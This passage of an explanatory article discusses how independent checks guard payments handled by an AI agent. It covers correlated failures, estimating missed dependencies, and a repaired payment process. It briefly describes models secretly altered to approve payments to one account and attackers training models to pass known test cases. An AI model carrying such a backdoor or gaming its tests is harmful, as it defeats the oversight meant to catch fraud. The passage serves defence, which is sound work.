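Adding a check works better when the new check is independent of the existing ones. If the company kept both similar models and added a telephone call that missed 5 per cent of every kind of request, only 0.08 per cent would get past all three checks.

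Independence matters just as much when checks decide by majority vote. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise their effective number of votes from 2.2 to 3.5, while adding more judges like them would raise it to at most about 2.6.

Making one check more thorough may also be cheaper than adding others. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review, which raised the share of bugs it caught by 5.3 percentage points at about the same cost. Multi-agent setups raised that share by an average of 2.8 points and cost 3.7 times as much. The same request hardly helped Claude Opus 5, which was already thorough.

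### What the tests miss

The company can mark a dependency as shared only if it is on the list. To estimate how many are missing, the company can have two people make lists independently. Suppose one finds 12 dependencies, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two thirds. If that person also found two thirds of all the dependencies, there are 15 in total, and the two lists together contain 14 of them. The true number is probably higher, because two people from the same company are likely to overlook the same obscure dependencies.

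Switching off one component at a time in a test system can reveal more dependencies. If the payment rule stops working when an engineer disconnects the supplier record, the rule depends on that record. A customer cannot do this to a vendor's suppliers, so a shared computing centre such as the one in Memphis may go unnoticed until it fails.

The coincident-failure ratio can also miss a dependency that matters only in an attack. Suppose somebody has altered both models so that they approve any payment to one account. Unless a test includes that account, both models will behave normally and the ratio will not change, however many ordinary test cases the company adds. Whatever the ratio, the company needs at least one check that the person who altered the models could not also alter.

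An attacker who learns the test cases can prepare an attack that they do not cover, or train a model to do well on them. Ghanem therefore advises companies to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly.

### The payment example, repaired

The company can now remove most of the repeated entries from its table. After measuring how often the two models fail together on forged messages, it buys the second model from another developer. The new model reads the supplier's original message and old invoices but not the agent's summary.

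The company moves the payment rule to its bank, which compares each account with its own history of payments. The rule now adds up payments to a new account, so five transfers of 40,000 pounds count as 200,000. Changing the rule takes two people from the finance department.

The approver signs in with a hardware key that the IT administrator does not control, rings the supplier on the number in the paper contract and types in the account number. For large transfers to new accounts, a second employee, chosen at random, also rings the supplier before the bank releases the money.

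| What the thief controls | Checks left before the changes | Checks left after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or its developer | None | Second model, rule, both callers |
| The supplier record | None | Second model, rule, both callers |
| The IT administrator's account | None | Rule, both callers |
| The approver | Agent, second model | Agent, second model, second caller |
| Nothing, but the policy does not cover the fraud | None | None |

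The forged message may still fool the agent, and if the forgery is good, it may fool the second model too. The bank holds the transfer because the company has never paid that account. The approver phones the supplier, who reads out the old account number. It doesn't match the number on the payment, so the bank doesn't send the money.

The last row of the table needs a different remedy. Suppose the thief registers as a new supplier, with a genuine contract, telephone number and bank account, and sends an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. Every check confirms that the account belongs to the supplier, which is all the payments policy requires. The finance director could change the policy to require the ordering department to confirm that the goods have arrived before the company pays.
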